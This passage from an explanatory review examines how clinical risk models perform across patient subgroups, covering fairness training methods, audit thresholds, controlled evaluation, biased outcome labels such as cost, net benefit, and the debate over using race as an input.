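| Worst-group selection by AUC | Other | AUC | +0.013 (0.0025 to 0.027) |
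| Worst-group selection by AUC | Female | AUC | +0.0070 (0.00019 to 0.015) |

Worst-group selection by AUC also raised the overall AUC by about 0.007, but it increased the overall calibration error and did not improve the worst subgroup's AUC. One reason may be that the researchers made this selection on an eighth of the data, which would contain only about 21 deaths among patients aged 18 to 29. With so few deaths, the version that looks best for the worst group may do so by chance.

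In predicting long stays, separate models and some versions of DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss. No alternative to ordinary training improved the readmission models. In both intensive care databases, ordinary training did best overall and in every subgroup.

Chance could account for several of the exceptions. The main mortality comparison has 234 results, covering six alternative models, 13 subgroups and three metrics. If no alternative made any difference, about six of the 95% intervals would still show an improvement. This estimate is rough because the results are closely related, but most of the intervals in the table come close to zero. The clearest exception is the improvement in calibration from separate models at ages 30 to 44, which is large compared with its interval and equals 44% of the group's incidence.

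The result for Black patients is less certain than its interval suggests. A change of 0.0035 in ACE amounts to about seven deaths among 2,047 test patients. The number of deaths in a group like this would vary by about six from one test set to another, but the resampling kept it fixed at about 41.

For the smallest groups, the lack of other improvements is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the "Other" group, with 181 deaths, the interval for the change in AUC was about 0.025 wide. There were only 41 deaths among Black patients, which would make their interval about twice as wide, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of 0.02 for them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lacked the power to detect some differences. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) argues more broadly that the benefits of using personal attributes as model inputs can be impossible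 to test statistically for individual groups.

The researchers note that they mainly tested flexible models on large datasets, so the alternatives might help more with simpler models, less data or more extreme imbalance. They also say their results do not show that ordinary training is enough to make a model equitable.

### Decimal errors in the preprint

The preprint and the published article differ on several numbers. For worst-group selection by sex, the preprint gives a change in overall AUC of 0.0067 with an interval from 0.0083 to 0.14, which excludes the estimate. The published article corrects the upper end to 0.014 but keeps 0.0083 as the lower end. The intervals for selection by age and by race start at 0.0012 and 0.0013, so the intended lower end for sex is probably 0.00083.

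The preprint also gives the improvement in AUC for the "Other" group as 0.13, which is ten times the published value and lies above the upper end of its own interval, 0.027. The published version is the better one to use, although its interval for men remains doubtful.

### A 2026 audit with fixed thresholds

Some evaluators now set a threshold in advance and flag every subgroup that crosses it. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. The model uses data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital within 30 days. Its overall AUC was 0.897 on a test set of 9,806 patients, 1,042 of whom died.

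They flagged a subgroup if its AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall value, or if its average predicted risk differed from its incidence by more than 0.02. Five of the 18 subgroups crossed a threshold:

- Patients aged 80 and over, with an AUC of 0.853.
- Patients in a mixed medical and surgical unit, with an AUC of 0.857.
- Black patients, whose average predicted risk was 2.4 percentage points too high.
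- Patients of other or unknown race, whose average predicted risk was 3.0 points too low.
- Patients in "other" types of intensive care unit, whose average predicted risk was 2.2 points too high.

How often a subgroup would cross these thresholds by chance depends on its size. The last two columns below estimate this rate for each threshold, supposing the model had its overall AUC in the subgroup and were perfectly calibrated there. The AUC estimates use the published intervals, and the calibration estimates assume that the Brier skill score is the same at every incidence.

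| | Patients | Deaths | False AUC flag | False calibration flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,465 | 608 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Other or unknown | 1,826 | 305 | Under 1% | About 1% |
| Black | 895 | 69 | 3% | About 1% |
| Hispanic | 348 | 28 | 18% | 10% |
| Asian | 272 | 33 | 13% | 22% |

With these thresholds, an audit of a model that worked equally well for all five groups would raise at least one false flag about half the time, nearly always for Hispanic or Asian patients. The thresholds can also miss real problems in the same groups. The average predicted risk for Asian patients was 1.8 points too low, not quite enough to raise a flag, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 points too low to 1.4 points too high.

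The five flags are hard to attribute to chance, because they all fell on groups of more than 800 patients. For Black patients, the interval for the calibration gap runs from about 1.0 to 3.9 points, and the model predicted about 32% more deaths than occurred. Their AUC was 0.906, above the overall value, so the model ranked these patients well but predicted risks that were too high, as APACHE IVa did. A caption in the article says the subgroup intervals overlap the overall estimate, but the intervals for both groups flagged for AUC end below it.

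A fixed calibration threshold also works badly for rare outcomes. A model that gave every Stanford patient aged 18 to 29 a risk of zero would pass the 0.02 threshold.

The choice of threshold can decide the result of an audit. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) allowed AUC gaps of up to 0.05 between subgroups in MIMIC-IV. The largest gap, between insurance groups, was 0.030, so the model passed. But its overall AUC was only 0.689, and a model that ranked patients no better than chance in every group would also have passed.

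### Later tests of the main finding

Several recent studies test some of Pfohl and colleagues' findings, but none of those discussed here repeats the full comparison of AUC, calibration error and loss.

The results for separate models are mixed. *Development and validation of cluster-specific diagnostic models for osteoporosis* divided people with chronic kidney disease into clusters by their clinical characteristics. In a cohort with clusters of 411 and 716 people, separate models were worse than a single model for everybody at distinguishing patients with osteoporosis from those without. In a much larger cohort, separate models did slightly better for a cluster of 48,883 people but worse for one of 26,794. A shortage of data may explain the results in the small cohort, but it probably doesn't explain the worse result in the cluster of 26,794.

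In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested demographic balancing on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained a neural network on 17,883 stays in MIMIC-IV, then retrained only its final layers on equal numbers of patients from 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, cutting every combination to the size of the smallest. The smallest combination in the test set had nine of the 4,400 patients, so if the training set was similar, balancing kept about 6% of it.

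After balancing, the model flagged fewer survivors as likely to die. Among Medicare patients, for example, the share of survivors flagged fell from about 31% to 23%, while sensitivity stayed at around 80% or higher. With reweighting, an alternative that gives some patients more influence during training, the model flagged almost no survivors. But its sensitivity across ethnicity groups was only about 15% to 45%, which Al Noman and colleagues consider a serious drawback.

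Those comparisons all use a threshold of 50%, which makes them hard to interpret. The reported sensitivity and false-positive rate imply that the balanced model gave 782 White patients a risk of at least 50%, and that only about 29% of them died. Its probabilities are therefore much too high. Reweighting may have lowered sensitivity partly by reducing the probabilities to more realistic levels, in which case a lower threshold could recover many of the missed deaths. Without a calibration curve for each method, the study cannot show which one is better for any subgroup.

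The combinations were also small, with a median of five deaths each. Sensitivity was 94% for Black women with Medicare and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 40% is two deaths out of five, with a 95% interval of 12% to 77%.

Methods for equalizing error rates can narrow a gap without helping anyone. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested three such methods on models that predict whether patients will leave opioid use disorder treatment early. All three narrowed some gaps between Black and White patients, but often by raising the error rate for at least one group, and sometimes for both. Reweighting narrowed the gap between age groups for two model types but widened it for two others, from 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points and from 4.4 to 7.4.

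Worst-group training also requires knowing which groups to protect. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows mathematically that protecting a list of known groups does not protect a group missing from the list, and can leave that group worse off than ordinary training would. A hospital that trained a model to improve results for the age band where it performed worst could therefore harm a racial group without noticing.

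Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the subgroups that need it, or recording more informative variables. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested a common way to collect more data, which is to add patients from other hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from each of 12 hospitals in eICU, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. This improved accuracy for some racial groups and reduced it for others. Choosing hospitals with more patients from the target group, or with similar patients, did not reliably help.

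Much of this variation could be noise. Each test used 400 patients, which at one hospital would include about 21 in the "Other" group. A single patient would then change that group's accuracy by almost 5 points. For Black patients, the best added source raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, the median source raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. A similar spread could arise even if every source were about equally useful. In another experiment, with MIMIC-IV, accuracy for Black patients in urgent admissions fell by 4.2 points after the researchers added emergency patients, but the urgent group included only 17 Black patients.

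The study gives good reason not to assume that records from other hospitals will help, but it does not test what Pfohl and colleagues recommend. Testing that would require many more patients from the neglected subgroup at the hospital where doctors will use the model, and a test set with enough events to measure any improvement.

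## What a performance gap between subgroups does and does not show

A performance gap between subgroups does not by itself show that a model is unfair, even when the gap is real and not due to chance. The common argument that it does assumes that a fair model performs equally well in every subgroup. In their 2025 paper on disaggregated evaluation, Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model can perform unequally.

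The best possible model gives each patient the true probability of the event, given the recorded facts. Suppose the risk of death depends only on a blood test, and in every subgroup it is 5% for patients with a normal result and 40% for those with an abnormal one. The result is abnormal for 10% of patients in group A and 50% of patients in group B. The table shows how the best possible model would perform if doctors treated patients with a risk above 20%.

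| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Log loss | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Share of events above the threshold | 47% | 89% |
| Share of non-events above the threshold | 7% | 39% |
| Absolute calibration error | 0 | 0 |

Only the calibration error is equal across the subgroups. The other metrics differ because the subgroups differ in patient mix and incidence, as earlier sections explained for AUC and log loss. More accurate predictions could not remove these gaps.

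### Four ways in which subgroups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues classify subgroup differences by what varies between the groups and what stays the same. In the clinical examples below, X stands for the model's inputs other than the subgroup.

- Covariate shift: the distribution of X differs, but patients with the same X have the same risk. For example, high blood pressure is more common in one group but raises the risk of stroke equally in both.
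- Outcome shift: the distribution of X is the same, but patients with the same X have different risks. Two groups may leave hospital with identical records, while one has less access to follow-up care and returns more often.
- Label shift: the incidence differs, but the disease looks the same in everyone who has it, and so does its absence. Flu may be more common in one group but cause the same symptoms in both.
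- Presentation shift: the incidence is the same, but the disease looks different. Heart attacks might be equally common among the men and women who come to an emergency department, while fewer of the women have chest pain.

The best possible model can be miscalibrated in some subgroups, depending on the type of shift and on whether the model uses the subgroup as an input.

| | Calibrated in every subgroup without this input? | With it? |
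|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome shift | Not in general | Yes |
| Label shift | Not in general | Yes |
| Presentation shift | Not in general | Yes |

Under label shift, calibration can conflict with equal error rates. Suppose groups C and D are equally large, 10% of patients in C and 40% in D have flu, and a cough is three times as common in people with flu as in people without it. Among patients with the cough, 25% in group C and 67% in group D have flu. A model that does not use the subgroup gives all of these patients a 50% probability of flu, which is too high for group C and too low for group D. An audit of error rates would still find no gap, because the model flags the same share of patients with flu in both groups, and the same share of patients without it. Adding the subgroup as an input corrects the probabilities but makes the error rates unequal at many thresholds.

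Real subgroups usually differ in several of these ways at once. The inputs may also predict the subgroup almost perfectly, and then the best model behaves as if the subgroup were one of its inputs.

### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to test whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap. It reweights the whole population to resemble one subgroup, then compares the two:

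1. Choose a control variable V, which can be the inputs, the outcome or the predicted risk.
2. Estimate each patient's probability of belonging to subgroup a, given V, and use it as that patient's weight.
3. Compute the metric over the whole test set with these weights. Call the result M<sub>a</sub>.
4. Subtract it from the ordinary result for the subgroup.

For a metric m that averages over patients, such as log loss, the statistic is

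T<sub>a</sub> = E[m(Y, p) | A = a] − M<sub>a</sub>

If T<sub>a</sub> is zero, the difference in V accounts for the gap between the subgroup and the population.

In the blood-test example, suppose the two groups are equally large. Group A makes up 64% of the patients with normal results and 17% of those with abnormal ones. Weighting patients by these shares gives a population in which 10% have an abnormal result, as in group A. The population's log loss falls from 0.341 to 0.246, which equals group A's loss, so T<sub>A</sub> is zero.

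The choice of V determines what the test can show. If the model does not use the subgroup as an input, controlling for the model's inputs tests whether patients with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Controlling for the predicted risk tests whether the subgroup's calibration curve matches the population's, the same comparison as in relative calibration error. Controlling for the outcome accounts for a gap only under label shift, and only if the model does not use the subgroup.

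Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, training models on 50,000 cases and testing them on 20,000 in each setting. As expected, controlling for the inputs removed the gaps under covariate shift and when the inputs revealed the subgroup. Controlling for predicted risk gave values of T<sub>a</sub> compatible with zero when the models were calibrated in each group. Adding the subgroup as an input improved log loss in every setting except those where controlling for the inputs removed the gaps.

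They then used California census records to compare six racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. The first task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people did. The inputs accounted for much of the performance gap, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly. The second task was to predict whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. The inputs generally did not account for the gaps in this task, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

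These results come from census records rather than clinical data, and nobody knows the true causes of the gaps in those records, so the results illustrate the method more than they validate it. The confidence intervals are also calculated as if the estimated weights were exact. With many inputs and a small subgroup, the weights could be quite wrong, and the intervals would then be too narrow.

Explaining a performance gap does not justify its cause. If a model performs differently because one group has more untreated high blood pressure, controlling for blood pressure can make T<sub>a</sub> zero, but the lack of treatment may still be unjust.

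### How a badly fitted model can pass

Pfohl and colleagues point out a serious weakness in their own method. Under covariate shift, any model that does not use the subgroup passes the test that controls for the inputs, however bad the model is.

Suppose a model ignores the blood test and gives everyone a risk of 5%. Patients with the same test result still have the same predictions and the same outcomes in both groups, so T<sub>a</sub> is zero. But the model underestimates the average risk by 3.5 percentage points in group A and by 17.5 points in group B. An evaluator who reported only that test results accounted for the gap would miss a failure that mainly affects group B.

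Controlling for predicted risk would reveal this model's flaw, because a prediction of 5% corresponds to different risks in the two groups. But other bad models pass that test. Suppose everyone in one group has a true risk of 20%, while in another group half the patients have a risk of 5% and half have 35%. A model that predicts 20% for everyone is perfectly calibrated in both groups. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 25%, nobody receives it, including the patients whose true risk is 35%.

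Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend controlled evaluation in addition to ordinary subgroup results. Checking whether a better model is possible requires a different test, such as training a more flexible model or a separate model for the subgroup and seeing whether it performs better there. In the income task, for example, separate models corrected a calibration problem in the small "Other" group that adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct.

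### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Equal performance across subgroups does not show that a model is fair. The best-known counterexample is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients with complex health needs for a program of extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

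The program is meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicts patients' medical costs over the next year. It does not use race as an input. Its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients as predictions of cost, but not as predictions of illness.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
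| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Care for Black patients costs $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include barriers to care and unequal treatment by doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have found the model valid.

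The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile, and 17.7% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above this cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual numbers of conditions, which a hospital cannot know in advance. Their experiment training one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions is a better guide to what a new model could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic conditions model.

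A count of chronic conditions could also be biased, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients.

An evaluator can look for this problem by testing the model against several measures of what doctors care about. If cost is the only measure in the test set, the evaluator cannot use that data to show that cost is a poor measure of need.

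### When patients are missing from the data

Metrics can also be misleading when the test set leaves out some patients. A study might drop people without a follow-up visit, and people who had a heart attack might be more likely to miss that visit.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated such a case by keeping 80% of the people without the event in both groups, but only 50% of those with the event in the first group and 25% in the second. In the remaining data, people whose true risk is 20% would appear to have a risk of 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. A model trained and tested on these data could look perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it would underestimate risk in the full population, especially in the second group.

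How much harm this does depends on why people are missing. For the best possible model that uses the subgroup as an input:

- If inclusion depends only on the inputs or the subgroup, the model remains calibrated in the full population.
- If it depends only on the outcome, the model is miscalibrated, but a given prediction still corresponds to the same actual risk in every group.
- If it depends on the outcome together with the subgroup or other inputs, neither property is guaranteed.

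Evaluators cannot identify the reason for a performance gap from the selected data alone. They need outside information, such as a death register that covers the people who did not return for follow-up.

### Errors near the treatment threshold

If doctors treat patients at or above a risk threshold, a calibration error changes treatment only when it puts a prediction on the wrong side of that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and two subgroups each have an absolute calibration error of 0.05. In one, the model predicts 7% for everyone but the true risk is 12%, so doctors treat none of the patients they should have treated. In the other, it predicts 40% but the true risk is 45%, so doctors treat everyone either way.

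Net benefit measures this difference. At a treatment threshold t, it is

Net benefit = (treated events / n) − (treated non-events / n) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to that of a missed event. At a threshold of t = 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments count as much as one missed event. In the subgroup with a true risk of 12%, treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.12 − 0.88/9 = 0.022. By treating nobody, doctors lose the equivalent of 22 correctly treated patients per 1,000.

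The best threshold depends on the harm H of treating someone who would not have the event and the benefit B of treating someone who would:

t = H/(H + B)

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that the same threshold is best for every subgroup if the model is calibrated in each one and the harms and benefits of treatment are the same across them. If a treatment causes more side effects in older patients, they need a higher threshold even if the model is calibrated. If the model is miscalibrated in a subgroup, doctors can use that subgroup's calibration curve to find the score that corresponds to the intended risk.

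Equalizing error rates across groups usually moves some groups away from their best threshold or makes the predictions less accurate. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues tested several fairness methods on models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. These methods typically did not give any group more net benefit than ordinary training with a suitable threshold chosen afterward. The study assumed that outcomes were recorded equally well in every group and that any number of people could be treated.

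Net benefit is not directly comparable between subgroups, because its maximum equals the subgroup's incidence. In the blood-test example, net benefit at a threshold of 20% is 0.025 in group A and 0.125 in group B, although every prediction is correct. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each subgroup's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces the model. It also discusses what to do when a hospital cannot treat everyone above the best threshold. Raising the threshold for everyone may maximize the total net benefit. Raising it less for the worst-off subgroup would help that subgroup but somewhat reduce the total net benefit.

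Developers can also train for net benefit directly. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smooth approximation of net benefit that can replace log loss in training.

### Three clinical calculators

*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) used Stanford records to examine what happens below treatment cutoffs. It covered three scores:

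- MELD predicts death from liver disease. Patients with a score below 15 have the lowest priority for a transplant.
- CHA<sub>2</sub>DS<sub>2</sub>-VASc predicts stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. A 2014 guideline recommends blood thinners at a score of 2 or more. A 2020 guideline raised the cutoff to 3 for women.
- sPESI predicts death within 30 days of a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors may consider early discharge for patients with a score of 0.

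For each score, the researchers computed the AUC and the share of patients below the cutoff who died or had a stroke. The table gives some of the results, with 95% intervals.

| | AUC | Died or had a stroke, below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| MELD, women | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) | 2.07% (0.78–3.64%) |
| MELD, men | 0.82 (0.72–0.90) | 1.21% (0.45–2.08%) |
| CHA<sub>2</sub>DS<sub>2</sub>-VASc, Hispanic, 2014 cutoff | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) | 3.30% (2.13–4.65%) |
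| CHA<sub>2</sub>DS<sub>2</sub>-VASc, Hispanic, 2020 cutoffs | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) | 1.78% (1.17–2.47%) |
| sPESI, White | 0.58 (0.55–0.61) | 12.77% (7.52–18.05%) |

The stroke score had its highest AUC in Hispanic patients, but under the 2014 guideline, Hispanic patients below the cutoff had the highest stroke rate of any racial or ethnic group. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration at a score of 1, just below the cutoff. sPESI had the same AUC in White and Hispanic patients, but among those with a score of 0, White patients died more often.

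The article's claim that the disparity in stroke rates vanishes under the 2020 guideline is misleading. That guideline raised the cutoff for women and left it unchanged for men. Everyone below the old cutoff is therefore also below the new one, so the number of strokes among patients below the cutoff cannot have fallen. The rate fell because the group now includes women with a score of 2, whose stroke rate was lower.

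Some of the other differences are also less certain than the article suggests. It reports p-values below 0.001 for the differences between women and men on MELD, but the intervals in the table imply p-values of about 0.3 for the death rates and 0.4 for the AUCs. The researchers used a t-test alongside 1,000 bootstrap samples and probably treated the resampled values as separate observations, which would make almost any difference look significant.

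The study measured only undertreatment, whereas net benefit would also count unnecessary treatment. The study still shows why evaluators should check calibration at the cutoff doctors use, in addition to AUC.

### Gaps by age and sex in a Scottish score

The false omission rate is the share of patients below a cutoff who have the event. It can differ between subgroups even when every predicted risk is correct, as a Scottish study illustrates. The SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors use it to find people who may need help before their health deteriorates. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) evaluated the score on records from 4.3 million people, also counting death within the year as an event.

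The score was well calibrated by age and sex. But at any given cutoff, the false omission rate was generally higher in people aged 65 and over than in people aged 25 and under. The false discovery rate, the share of people above the cutoff who do not have the event, was higher in the younger group.

A calibrated score can produce both gaps. In an invented example, each age group has 1,000 people, every predicted risk is correct, and the cutoff is 10%.

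| | 25 and under | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People below the cutoff | 950 at 4% | 500 at 8% |
| People above the cutoff | 50 at 20% | 500 at 30% |
| False omission rate | 4% | 8% |
| False discovery rate | 80% | 70% |
| Share of all events below the cutoff | 79% | 21% |

Older people below the cutoff tend to be closer to it than younger people below it, so a larger share of them have the event. Among people above the cutoff, the younger ones tend to be closer to it, so a smaller share of them have the event. In the last row, younger people appear worse off instead, because most of their events occur below the cutoff. Thoma and colleagues call the false omission rate the probability of a false negative, but many other studies use "false negative rate" for the measure in the last row. Readers who confuse the two could draw the wrong conclusion about which age group the score works less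 well for.

To explain the missed events, the researchers looked at people with a score below 10% who were admitted or died. Among men, external causes such as accidents, assaults and self-harm were clearly more common in this low-score group than among all admissions. This pattern was much weaker among women. Health records contain little that predicts accidents, so part of the performance gap between men and women probably reflects how predictable their admissions are. In people aged 65 and over, heart and circulatory problems were overrepresented among the missed events, while respiratory problems were underrepresented. The researchers did not estimate how much of each gap these causes explain.

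Thoma and colleagues conclude that the gaps do not indicate a problem with the score itself, and that equalizing error rates would make it less accurate overall. Their calibration results support this for age and sex. They are more cautious about ethnicity, which was missing for 11.5% of people. Those people were 62 on average, compared with about 41 for people recorded as white and 39 for people recorded as non-white. The results by ethnicity therefore underrepresent older people.

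Good calibration for admissions also does not show that the score identifies the people who would benefit most from help. If some groups have less access to hospitals, their admissions may understate their needs, as costs did in the American algorithm. The researchers did not study what doctors did with the scores, and say they cannot identify inequity in the care people received.

### Race as an input

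When risk differs between racial groups among patients with the same recorded characteristics, adding race to the model can improve calibration in each group, but whether developers should add it is disputed.

*Designing equitable algorithms* uses a diabetes screening model to argue for including race and ethnicity as inputs. Without them, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be screened even though the expected costs outweighed the benefits. Including them avoids these systematic errors. On this view, leaving out race is unfair because people with the same risk then receive different care.

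Opponents of using race in clinical algorithms argue that it is a social category and a poor substitute for the causes of disease. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an academic organization that calls race a "dynamic, sociopolitical category" and objects to its use as a proxy. Medical societies have begun to remove race from their algorithms. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided against using race to interpret lung tests, after evidence that doctors were underdiagnosing lung disease in Black patients.

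In the diabetes model, race helps predict whether a person has a disease that a test can confirm. Adjusting lung tests for race, by contrast, changes what counts as a normal result, so it can make poor lung function look healthy. An argument against adjusting lung tests for race therefore does not settle whether a diabetes model should use race.

Better measurements could ease the choice between including race in a model and leaving it out. The study of clinical calculators cites newer kidney function equations, which leave out race and can use a blood marker called cystatin C instead. If such measurements capture the reasons for the difference in risk, race adds little to the prediction. Until they are available, leaving out race can put some patients on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

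Adding race to a model's inputs does not fix a bias in the outcome it predicts. The American algorithm for extra care was already about equally well calibrated for cost in Black and White patients, so adding race would have changed little, and sicker Black patients would still have received the same scores as healthier White patients. Leaving race out does not guarantee equal treatment either, since that algorithm never used it.

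Developers can measure the effect of including race by training the model with and without it, then comparing calibration near the treatment threshold and net benefit in each subgroup. There is little reason to include race if doing so moves hardly anyone across the threshold. The case is much stronger if it moves many people and the outcome is a sound measure of what doctors want to prevent. The comparison requires enough events in each group and reliable records of race, and it does not measure harms such as a loss of trust among patients who object to the use of race.
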